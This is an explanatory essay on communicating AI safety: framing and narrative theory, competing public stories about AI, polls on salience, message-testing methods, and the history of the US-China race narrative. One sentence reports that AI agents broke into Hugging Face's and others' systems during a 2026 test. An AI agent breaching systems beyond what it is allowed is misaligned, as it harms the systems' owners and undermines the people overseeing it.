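# Communicating AI safety: narratives, framing, and the choice of message, medium and audience

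## What frames and narratives are, and which ones surround AI

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or people losing control of the systems they build. It includes technical research, policy and advocacy, and the people who do it have to explain the dangers to legislators, journalists and voters who don't usually read technical papers. They disagree about how to do this. Some talk about human extinction, some prefer to talk about lost jobs and cyberattacks, and some present safety as part of staying ahead of China. Scholars of political communication study such choices as framing and narrative.

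*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who expect it soon think that AI systems will take over most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this loop, called "recursive self-improvement", will sharply speed up progress. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out this reasoning. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as early as the following year.

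*Extinction risk*, or existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The worry is that people could not stop a system that was more capable than they are and had conflicting goals. Many AI researchers share this worry to some degree. On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave such an outcome a probability of 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was phrased, and the average answer was between 15 and 20 per cent.

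### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out more than others. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, identifies four functions of framing: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. In his example, the cold-war frame in American news, reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence can serve several of these functions, and a text need not serve all four.

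What a speaker leaves out can matter as much as what they include. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued over whether to fight at once or to try sanctions first and probably fight later. Hardly anyone prominent proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people came to favour it, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. He also cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect, because readers bring their own beliefs. Someone with strong views on civil liberties may reject mandatory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a matter of public health.

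Researchers use "framing" in two different senses. One, equivalence framing, means presenting the same facts in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students at two universities a problem about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option. The expected number of survivors is 200 in every case, so there is no arithmetical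 reason for the preference to change.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved adds a little less to the appeal of an outcome, so saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and people prefer the sure option. Each additional death also adds a little less to how bad an outcome feels, so 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, and people prefer the gamble. An equivalent pair of frames for AI would be that researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, or that they put the chance of avoiding it at 90 per cent.

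Emphasis frames stress different facts about the same issue. In an example from Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (2025), a politician talking about homeless families can focus on children's right to safe housing or on the cost of emergency shelters. Both points may be true, but they convey different information. A review by Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames.

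When an emphasis frame changes people's answers, the new facts it introduces may be the cause, which makes the effect hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion, as Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object. Some scholars want to drop emphasis frames from framing research for that reason. Defenders reply that real politicians rarely just reword the same facts. Equivalence frames can also convey extra information, since a speaker who mentions the third of voters against a policy, rather than the two-thirds in favour, hints at where he stands.

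Nearly every choice in AI communication is about which argument to emphasize, rather than how to word the same argument. Rivalry with China and harm to children, for example, are different arguments. Campaigners can still use an experiment to find out which works better, but they have no reason to expect a swing as large as the fifty points in the disease problem.

### Narratives and memes

A frame can fit in a single sentence, while a narrative is a larger story, with actors, a conflict and an expected ending, within which many separate messages make sense. FrameWorks Institute's *The features of narratives* (2021), written for people who work for social change, defines narratives as "patterns of meaning that cut across and tie together specific stories". For example, someone who already thinks of AI as a race between countries will see a news item about Chinese chip factories, a senator's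 speech against a state AI law and an advertisement for a new data centre as parts of the same story, even though they seem to have little in common.

A meme is a short idea or phrase that spreads by being repeated, often detached from its original argument. The "paperclip maximizer", for example, began as a thought experiment about a machine that consumes all available resources in pursuit of a trivial objective. It was part of a wider argument that almost any final goal would give a capable AI reason to seek power, but many people know about the paperclips without knowing the argument. Other memes are hard for outsiders to understand. Jaipragas (2026), in *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, complains about the large amount of jargon, including "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

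*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, competing framings of AI create coalitions, policy demands and collective action.

### Five public stories about AI

Scholars classify the public argument about AI differently. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an earlier scheme of four narratives (existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks), while *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three groups and examines how their visions of risk constrain governments. Five narratives cover most of what newspaper readers encountered about AI in 2026, and Entman's functions show where they differ.

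| Story | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race to be won | A rival country may build the strongest AI first | The rival's ambition, and its access to American technology | Giving up the lead is irresponsible | Build quickly; keep chips and models from the rival |
| A danger to everyone | AI may escape human control | Companies build systems faster than they learn to control them | Nobody may gamble with everyone's lives | Slow down, pause or ban superintelligence |
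| A distraction from present harms | Talk of future catastrophe hides damage that AI does now | Companies and funders gain from such talk | It is self-serving, and unjust to those already suffering | Labour protection, limits on surveillance, corporate accountability |
| An ordinary technology | Inflated forecasts lead to bad policy | Forecasters neglect diminishing returns and slow adoption | Hype and panic are both mistakes | Adapt existing laws as problems appear |
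| An unstoppable development | Powerful AI is coming, ready or not | Many actors can build it, and none can halt the rest | Refusing to take part is futile | Take part, and steer |

People who see AI as a race between the United States and China can still disagree about policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for the race in *The Coming AI Backlash*. He expects the side with the better AI model to have a decisive advantage in future wars, and he thinks all other national security priorities depend on the American lead. He would deny China chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and models. But he also wants the government to test AI models for safety before release, as it tests medicines, and he thinks a bigger lead makes this feasible. President Donald Trump, by contrast, has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter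 rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, is a prominent proponent of the view that AI endangers everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for what comes next. He also thinks that a company that builds superintelligence to set a good example draws its competitors into building it too. Sceptics ask how software could kill anyone. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, answers that it could do so through engineered viruses, though he concedes that many biologists think even a very capable AI would lack the data to design one.

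The academic case for extinction risk has also drawn criticism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims, often unsupported, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. However, their search dates from September 2024. They also restricted it to journals, though they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so they probably missed many of the arguments that advocates rely on.

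James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by distracting the public from current problems, such as algorithms that dictate warehouse workers' movements. It also lets executives who warn of catastrophe pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment. As evidence, he cites an American executive order that mentioned labour and civil rights but put its most forceful obligations on large future models, and a British taskforce with a mandate centred on extreme risks. He still credits the theorists of superintelligence with clarifying real questions about control. Other critics go further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of speakers on AI risk, records the claims that fiction has conditioned the public's fear and that the fear expresses male status anxiety.

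Noahpinion argues against the charge of self-interest, saying that company heads who ask for a slowdown are probably sincere because it would let upstart competitors catch up. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts this argument. He says that Anthropic, whose head made the most prominent such request, was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. His main objection is that an industry should not police itself, even if everyone in it is sincere.

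The ordinary-technology story draws on sceptics of rapid self-improvement such as the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. As Noah Smith summarises him in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, AI can so far automate only short pieces of AI research, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, and further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. By contrast, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guessed in a report that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. Smith warns that the report rests on data that outsiders cannot check. Even if Naam is right, he has shown only that AI will not suddenly begin improving itself at a runaway pace. The ordinary-technology story also requires AI to spread as slowly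 as electricity or the internet did, over decades.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a moderate version of the belief that nobody can stop AI. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Many of his peers reason that if they stopped, somebody less careful would carry on. Karpf answers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and O'Sullivan argues that the prediction fulfils itself because investors, researchers and governments act on it. The builders' reasoning shows that one company cannot stop AI by stopping work, but it leaves open whether governments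 acting together could.

### From elites to the public

For most of its history, the argument about extinction risk from AI involved only a few specialists and wealthy patrons. O'Sullivan traces it from mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s to an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that became required reading in Silicon Valley. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, supplied money and encouraged its members to take jobs in government and AI companies. Open letters brought the argument to a wider audience in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and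 nuclear war. Both were still aimed largely at leaders, and leaders took notice. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament that September.

In 2025 campaigners turned to the general public. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a trade book that September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a month later the Future of Life Institute invited anyone to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence. By the autumn of 2026 the subject was on national television, after the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely online. Campaigners were also organising protests. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz pointed readers to one at Anthropic on 19 November, the day the company's shares went on sale.

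### What changed in 2026

Until 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI relied mostly on thought experiments. That summer, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face and others during a test. In September Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slower growth in AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. Campaigners could now cite a real incident, and they no longer had to assume that the whole industry would oppose them. But the break-in can support different narratives, serving as a warning about control, as proof of corporate negligence, or as a reason to make sure that the strongest agents are American.

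Audiences remained far apart in their responses to Amodei's second essay, posted on 30 November. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent testing, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. He also asked for tighter export controls, arguing that a lead over China would give American companies time to be careful, so his plan uses both the race frame and the danger frame. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and promoted the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to ban superintelligence. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic and presented the plan as one company head asking Washington to impose his own rules on all his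 competitors.

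## Setting a goal for a message and testing whether it meets it

A message about AI that achieves one goal may not achieve another. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on survey experiments in which the polling firm measured how much each of more than 1,000 short videos raised support for the Democratic Party. Populist videos about AI raised support more than videos on other topics. In a sample script, the speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years and promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. The speaker never asks for safer AI or slower development. A party strategist has good reason to use this script, but the experiments don't show whether it would help someone who wants Congress to require safety tests.

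Campaigners therefore need to set a goal before they write a message, because the goal determines whom they should address and what they should measure afterwards.

| Goal | Measurable outcome | Who can deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Share who have seen, read or heard about the issue | The general public, or a chosen part of it |
| Belief | Share who accept a stated claim, or the probability they give it | The same people, once they have heard the claim |
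| Salience | Share who name AI among their top issues | Voters |
| Support for a policy | Share who choose the policy over a named alternative | Voters, party members, professional bodies |
| Personal action | Letters sent, money given, votes cast | People who already care |
| A decision by an official or company | A law passed, a rule enforced, a release delayed | Legislators, regulators, executives |
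| Reciprocal restraint by a rival | A limit that the rival also adopts and that others can verify | The rival government or company |

Reaching one of these goals doesn't guarantee reaching the next. By 2025, Americans were seeing, reading or hearing more about AI than about healthcare costs or Social Security, according to Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), but few treated it as a top issue.

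An announcement can also fall short of a decision, so a campaign that counts the announcement as its outcome may declare victory too early. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, the large computing facilities on which AI runs. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state kept issuing some permits until an advocacy group noticed, and that the state then shut down its automatic permit system.

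Restraint by a rival country is the hardest outcome to measure, because a campaigner's own public cannot bring it about and polling them cannot detect it. Some messages may even make it less likely. For example, a speech that wins votes in Congress for export controls by calling China an enemy could make Chinese officials less willing to accept limits of their own.

### Concern and salience

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they consider important, which is different from whether they say it worries them when asked. Practitioners sometimes use the word differently. Yanni, who asked on an effective altruism forum for research on AI safety outreach, uses it to mean whether people remember a message and attribute it correctly.

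The survey behind Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) shows why the distinction matters. In June 2025 the foundation, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites this survey as one of several in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Only 31 per cent of Seismic's respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

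A year later the gap was still wide in the United States. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. They make up roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who named AI, although rounding makes the comparison rough. If it holds, convincing people that AI may kill everyone would do little by itself to make them vote on it.

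More people call AI important when pollsters let them say the same of many other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) put AI 11th of 16 issues in October, with 44 per cent of registered voters calling it very important to their vote, against 84 per cent for the economy. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave this rating to about eight issues, whereas The Argument's respondents could name only two.

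Polls that ask about AI in other ways get different results. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* covers a poll in which about four in ten voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new AI laws, while eight in ten wanted the same for living costs. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. The longer horizon probably raised AI's ranking, since many people expect AI to matter more later. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 74 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. These percentages aren't comparable with one another, so a campaign that wants to track salience should keep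 asking one question in the same words.

Two groups can support a policy equally but differ in how much the issue matters to them. The AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted mandatory safety testing before release. But in Pew's October survey, 54 per cent of Democratic voters and only 34 per cent of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. Someone working with Republicans therefore has little need to argue for testing, and more need to explain why it should take priority over violent crime or immigration.

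Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an issue's salience to the public determines who makes policy on it. When the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome, and in Washington they expect the technology lobby to prevail. They point to civil rights and gun rights as issues that campaigns pushed onto the political agenda by raising their salience. This reasoning fits laws that need many votes, but it fits less well when the goal is to persuade one regulator to adopt a technical standard, which may not require the public's attention.

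### Four kinds of test

In a randomised framing experiment, researchers assign people at random to different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. A control group gets no message, or an unrelated text. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the message. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference, which none of the other three methods can establish.

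MaxDiff is a way of ranking many messages efficiently. Participants see a small set of messages, pick the most and least compelling, then repeat this with other sets. Picking the best and worst of four messages reveals the order of five of the six possible pairs, and a statistical model combines thousands of such choices into a score for each message. Trippenbach and colleagues used a test of this kind with 1,063 people. The scores only compare the messages on the list with each other, so it's possible that all of them change minds or that none do. Participants are also judging what sounds compelling, which may differ from what would change their own view.

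In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider while they listen to a message, and researchers plot the average rating second by second. The plot shows where ratings rise or fall, so a speechwriter can cut a jarring phrase and keep the rest. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes such a test, in which participants rated the persuasiveness of five AI policy messages. A high line means that listeners liked what they were hearing at that moment, but researchers would need a further question and a control group to find out whether anybody had changed their mind about a policy.

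A before-and-after survey without a control group can show that opinion changed after a campaign or event, but not why. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026 and found that its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue. Almost any campaign that ran during that year could have recorded a rise in AI's importance, even if the campaign had no effect. To separate the campaign's effect from that of the news, its organisers would have to ask the same questions of similar people who had not seen it.

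### How many people a test needs

Most message tests are too small to settle the questions people want them to answer. Suppose that about half of the public supports a policy and researchers want to know whether a message changes that. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the level of support and d is the difference they want to detect. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of declaring an effect when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

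With p at 0.5, the term 2p(1 − p) is also 0.5. For a difference of 5 percentage points, d² is 0.0025, so n is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the sample. For a difference of 2 points, d² is 0.0004 and n is about 9,800 people per group.

Researchers often need a larger sample to compare two messages with each other than to compare one message with no message. If one message raises support by 7 points and another by 5, researchers can fairly easily show that either works better than no message. To show that the first works better than the second, they have to detect a gap of 2 points, which takes nearly 20,000 people across the two groups.

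Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. With 400 people per group, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, researchers will miss it about seven times in ten, and when they find it, they will report 7 points or more. A campaign that tests many messages on small groups and picks the best performer should therefore expect that message to have a smaller effect than it had in the test.

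The formula assumes a simple random sample, which few pollsters have. They usually weight their respondents to match the population, which makes their estimates somewhat less precise. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its poll of 1,007 voters, about the same as for a simple random sample of 540. Two such polls, one before a campaign and one after, could differ by nearly 6 points through sampling error alone.

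### Two experiments on attitudes to AI

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 2,142 participants after excluding the fastest 5 per cent and those who could not say what the study was about.

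One text said that AI could lower energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with other measures. The other said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland does. Each came in two versions, one attributed to scientists and one to the news media, and a control group read nothing. Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100.

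Both texts changed beliefs substantially. The control group averaged 8.5 on whether AI would be good for the environment. The average was 20.5 points higher among people who read the positive text and 29.4 points lower among those who read the negative text.

The effect on policy support was smaller. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from a control average of 41.7. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. For the 5.4-point effect, Brodeur and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.027 using a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. That is legitimate for a prediction registered in advance, but the more usual two-sided test would give 0.054, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance.

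Other outcomes followed no simple pattern. The positive text raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, but that text had praised this technology. The negative text lowered how much people said they would use chatbots in future by 9.3 points but left their preference between ordinary and AI-enabled thermostats unchanged. It made almost no difference whether the text cited scientists or the media.

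In a larger experiment in May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 people from a commercial panel matched to the American census. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another group read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits for health, work, public safety and education, and a third read a 405-word mock article about its risks in the same areas. The researchers measured responses on seven-point scales.

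The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for its further development by 0.67. The article about benefits raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. Reading about risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21, while reading about benefits had no significant effect on it. People who read about risks became less inclined to think that science solves problems, by 0.22 points, which is a side effect campaigners may not want.

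The two experiments found similar effects once their scales are made comparable. The negative messages moved beliefs by 15 per cent of the scale's full width in the environmental study and 13 per cent in the study with news articles, but moved support for regulation by only about 3 per cent in each. Support may have risen so little partly because people already favoured regulation, which left less room for a rise. A large change in what people believe about AI is therefore poor evidence of a comparable change in the policies they want.

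Length probably matters too. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used a single sentence, which warned that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among those who saw it and 58 per cent among those who saw no message. By the formula above, detecting a 3-point difference reliably would take more than 4,000 people per group. But longer messages contain several arguments, and the researchers who used full articles acknowledge that they cannot tell which argument produced the effect.

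### How tests mislead

Participants may guess what answers the researchers want and give them. In the environmental study, those who read a message had to rate what it said about AI's environmental impact, on the same kind of scale they used for their own belief. This confirmed that they had understood the text, but it may also have revealed what the study was about. The control group had no such question. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the control group an unrelated text with a similar check, and by hiding the important question among others.

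Both teams also had a captive audience, which campaigners lack. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents. The researchers who used the news articles removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. The control group had no article to read, so impatient people were removed only from the other two groups, which may have distorted the comparison. Outside a survey, impatient people make up much of the audience, so a message that persuades careful readers may do worse than a less persuasive one that people stop to look at.

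Effects often fade, and both teams measured theirs immediately. Brodeur and colleagues list durability and repeated exposure among the questions for future research. To test whether a message's effect lasts until a November vote, a campaign would need to survey the same people again weeks after they saw it, which costs more and loses some participants.

Participants in both experiments also read only one side. In public debate an opponent will answer, often by offering a different remedy, and merely changing the alternative can shift opinion a great deal. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections, support for the same ban fell to 38 per cent. A campaigner who tested only the first comparison would overestimate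 support for a ban against an opponent who proposed such rules and protections.

Researchers who measure many outcomes will find some effects by chance. Brodeur and colleagues compared how persuasive scientists and the media were on a long list of questions, and found a difference only for AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, a single difference could easily be due to chance.

The most serious gap is between what people say and what they do. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But real candidates also differ on many other issues. After the midterm elections in November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans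 opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Polls can also understate how strongly people will react to an event. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, recalls that surveys showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. He expects something similar with AI if a danger that is now theoretical becomes real.

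People's stated views predicted their votes better when they voted on the issue alone. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit them. A campaign against data centres can count that as success, but it is much weaker evidence for a campaign about AI safety, because 28 per cent of the August respondents cited environmental damage as a reason for opposing the centres and only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI and its industry.

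## How the story of an AI race spread and what it does

In Washington, the people campaigners speak to often already have the *race narrative* in mind, in which countries or companies compete to build advanced AI first and the winner gains lasting dominance. The day after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies dismissed the industry's safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

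Anyone responding to a story like this should find out who tells it, what they ask for, whether it is accurate, and what happens when people believe it. The answers are largely independent of one another, so a company that profits from the race narrative may still be right about China, and an accurate account of rivalry may lead governments to make bad decisions.

### How race talk does harm

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The distinction matters because fear of a rival who isn't hurrying can make people hurry, and their haste can start a real race. They warn that companies and governments might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. They also accept that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as competition for a small pool of researchers and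 China's ambitious goals.

People cut corners when they think a delay is too risky. A two-month safety test normally costs a company two months of sales. If its managers believe that whoever finishes first will dominate for good, they will think the same delay could lose them everything, and skipping the test will look prudent. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has applied this reasoning to military AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims don't quite match its users'. In a formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country trailing closely behind a very hostile rival gambles on unsafe technology, so rhetoric that makes rivals more hostile could add to the pressure.

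Race talk can also make debate less open by turning a question about safety into one about loyalty. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Semafor reported that experts found it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving opposition to data centres. But legislators who expect such accusations may stay quiet or stop inviting Chinese scientists. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh had already listed the sharing of expertise among his concerns about a race.

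The risk of conflict rises if both governments think that AI will decide which of them dominates, because each then has a reason to act first. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo warns that this way of thinking has taken hold in Washington and could contribute to a conflict over Taiwan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. They add that both sides could lose control of the technology itself, a danger that earlier arms races did not have.

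### From China's 2017 plan to Trump's 2026 speeches

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies and their allies used the race narrative. Lu retells much of that account in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed immediately. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people.) One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting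 American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors.

The narrative entered official strategy with the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission said that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

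Some of the people behind those controls came from the AI safety movement. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked at the commission and then in the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that shaped the administration's thinking. Many in these circles believed AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive advantage. They wanted to slow China down, but they also helped establish the story of an AI race, which other people later used to argue against safety rules.

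By 2024, the story of an AI race had become an argument against restricting American companies. That year, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

President Trump took up this version when he returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and his adviser David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and proposes removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. Members of Congress also proposed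 a ten-year moratorium on such laws, and supporters said America would lose to China without it. Despite this argument, Congress did not enact the moratorium (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

The race narrative won in May 2026, at least for a time, when Trump postponed an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, developers would have voluntarily shown their most capable models to the government 14 to 90 days before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports his explanation that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". This is better evidence of the narrative's influence than any lobbying campaign, because Trump made the decision himself and gave the race as his reason. But Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*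 (2026) shows that he had signed an order on AI by 3 June, so his concern for the lead did not rule out all government action.

### Who tells the story and what they ask for

Many of those who promote the story of an AI race benefit from it. While Palantir and Scale AI were urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, found that companies and security officials used the race as an argument against antitrust and privacy rules and for state support.

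The requests are so varied that the race seems to justify almost anything. Samm Sacks, a Chinese technology policy specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Some requests contradict each other. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. The administration resumed the sale of some Nvidia chips to China at about the time it published "Winning the Race", and Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes security experts' anger at the decision.

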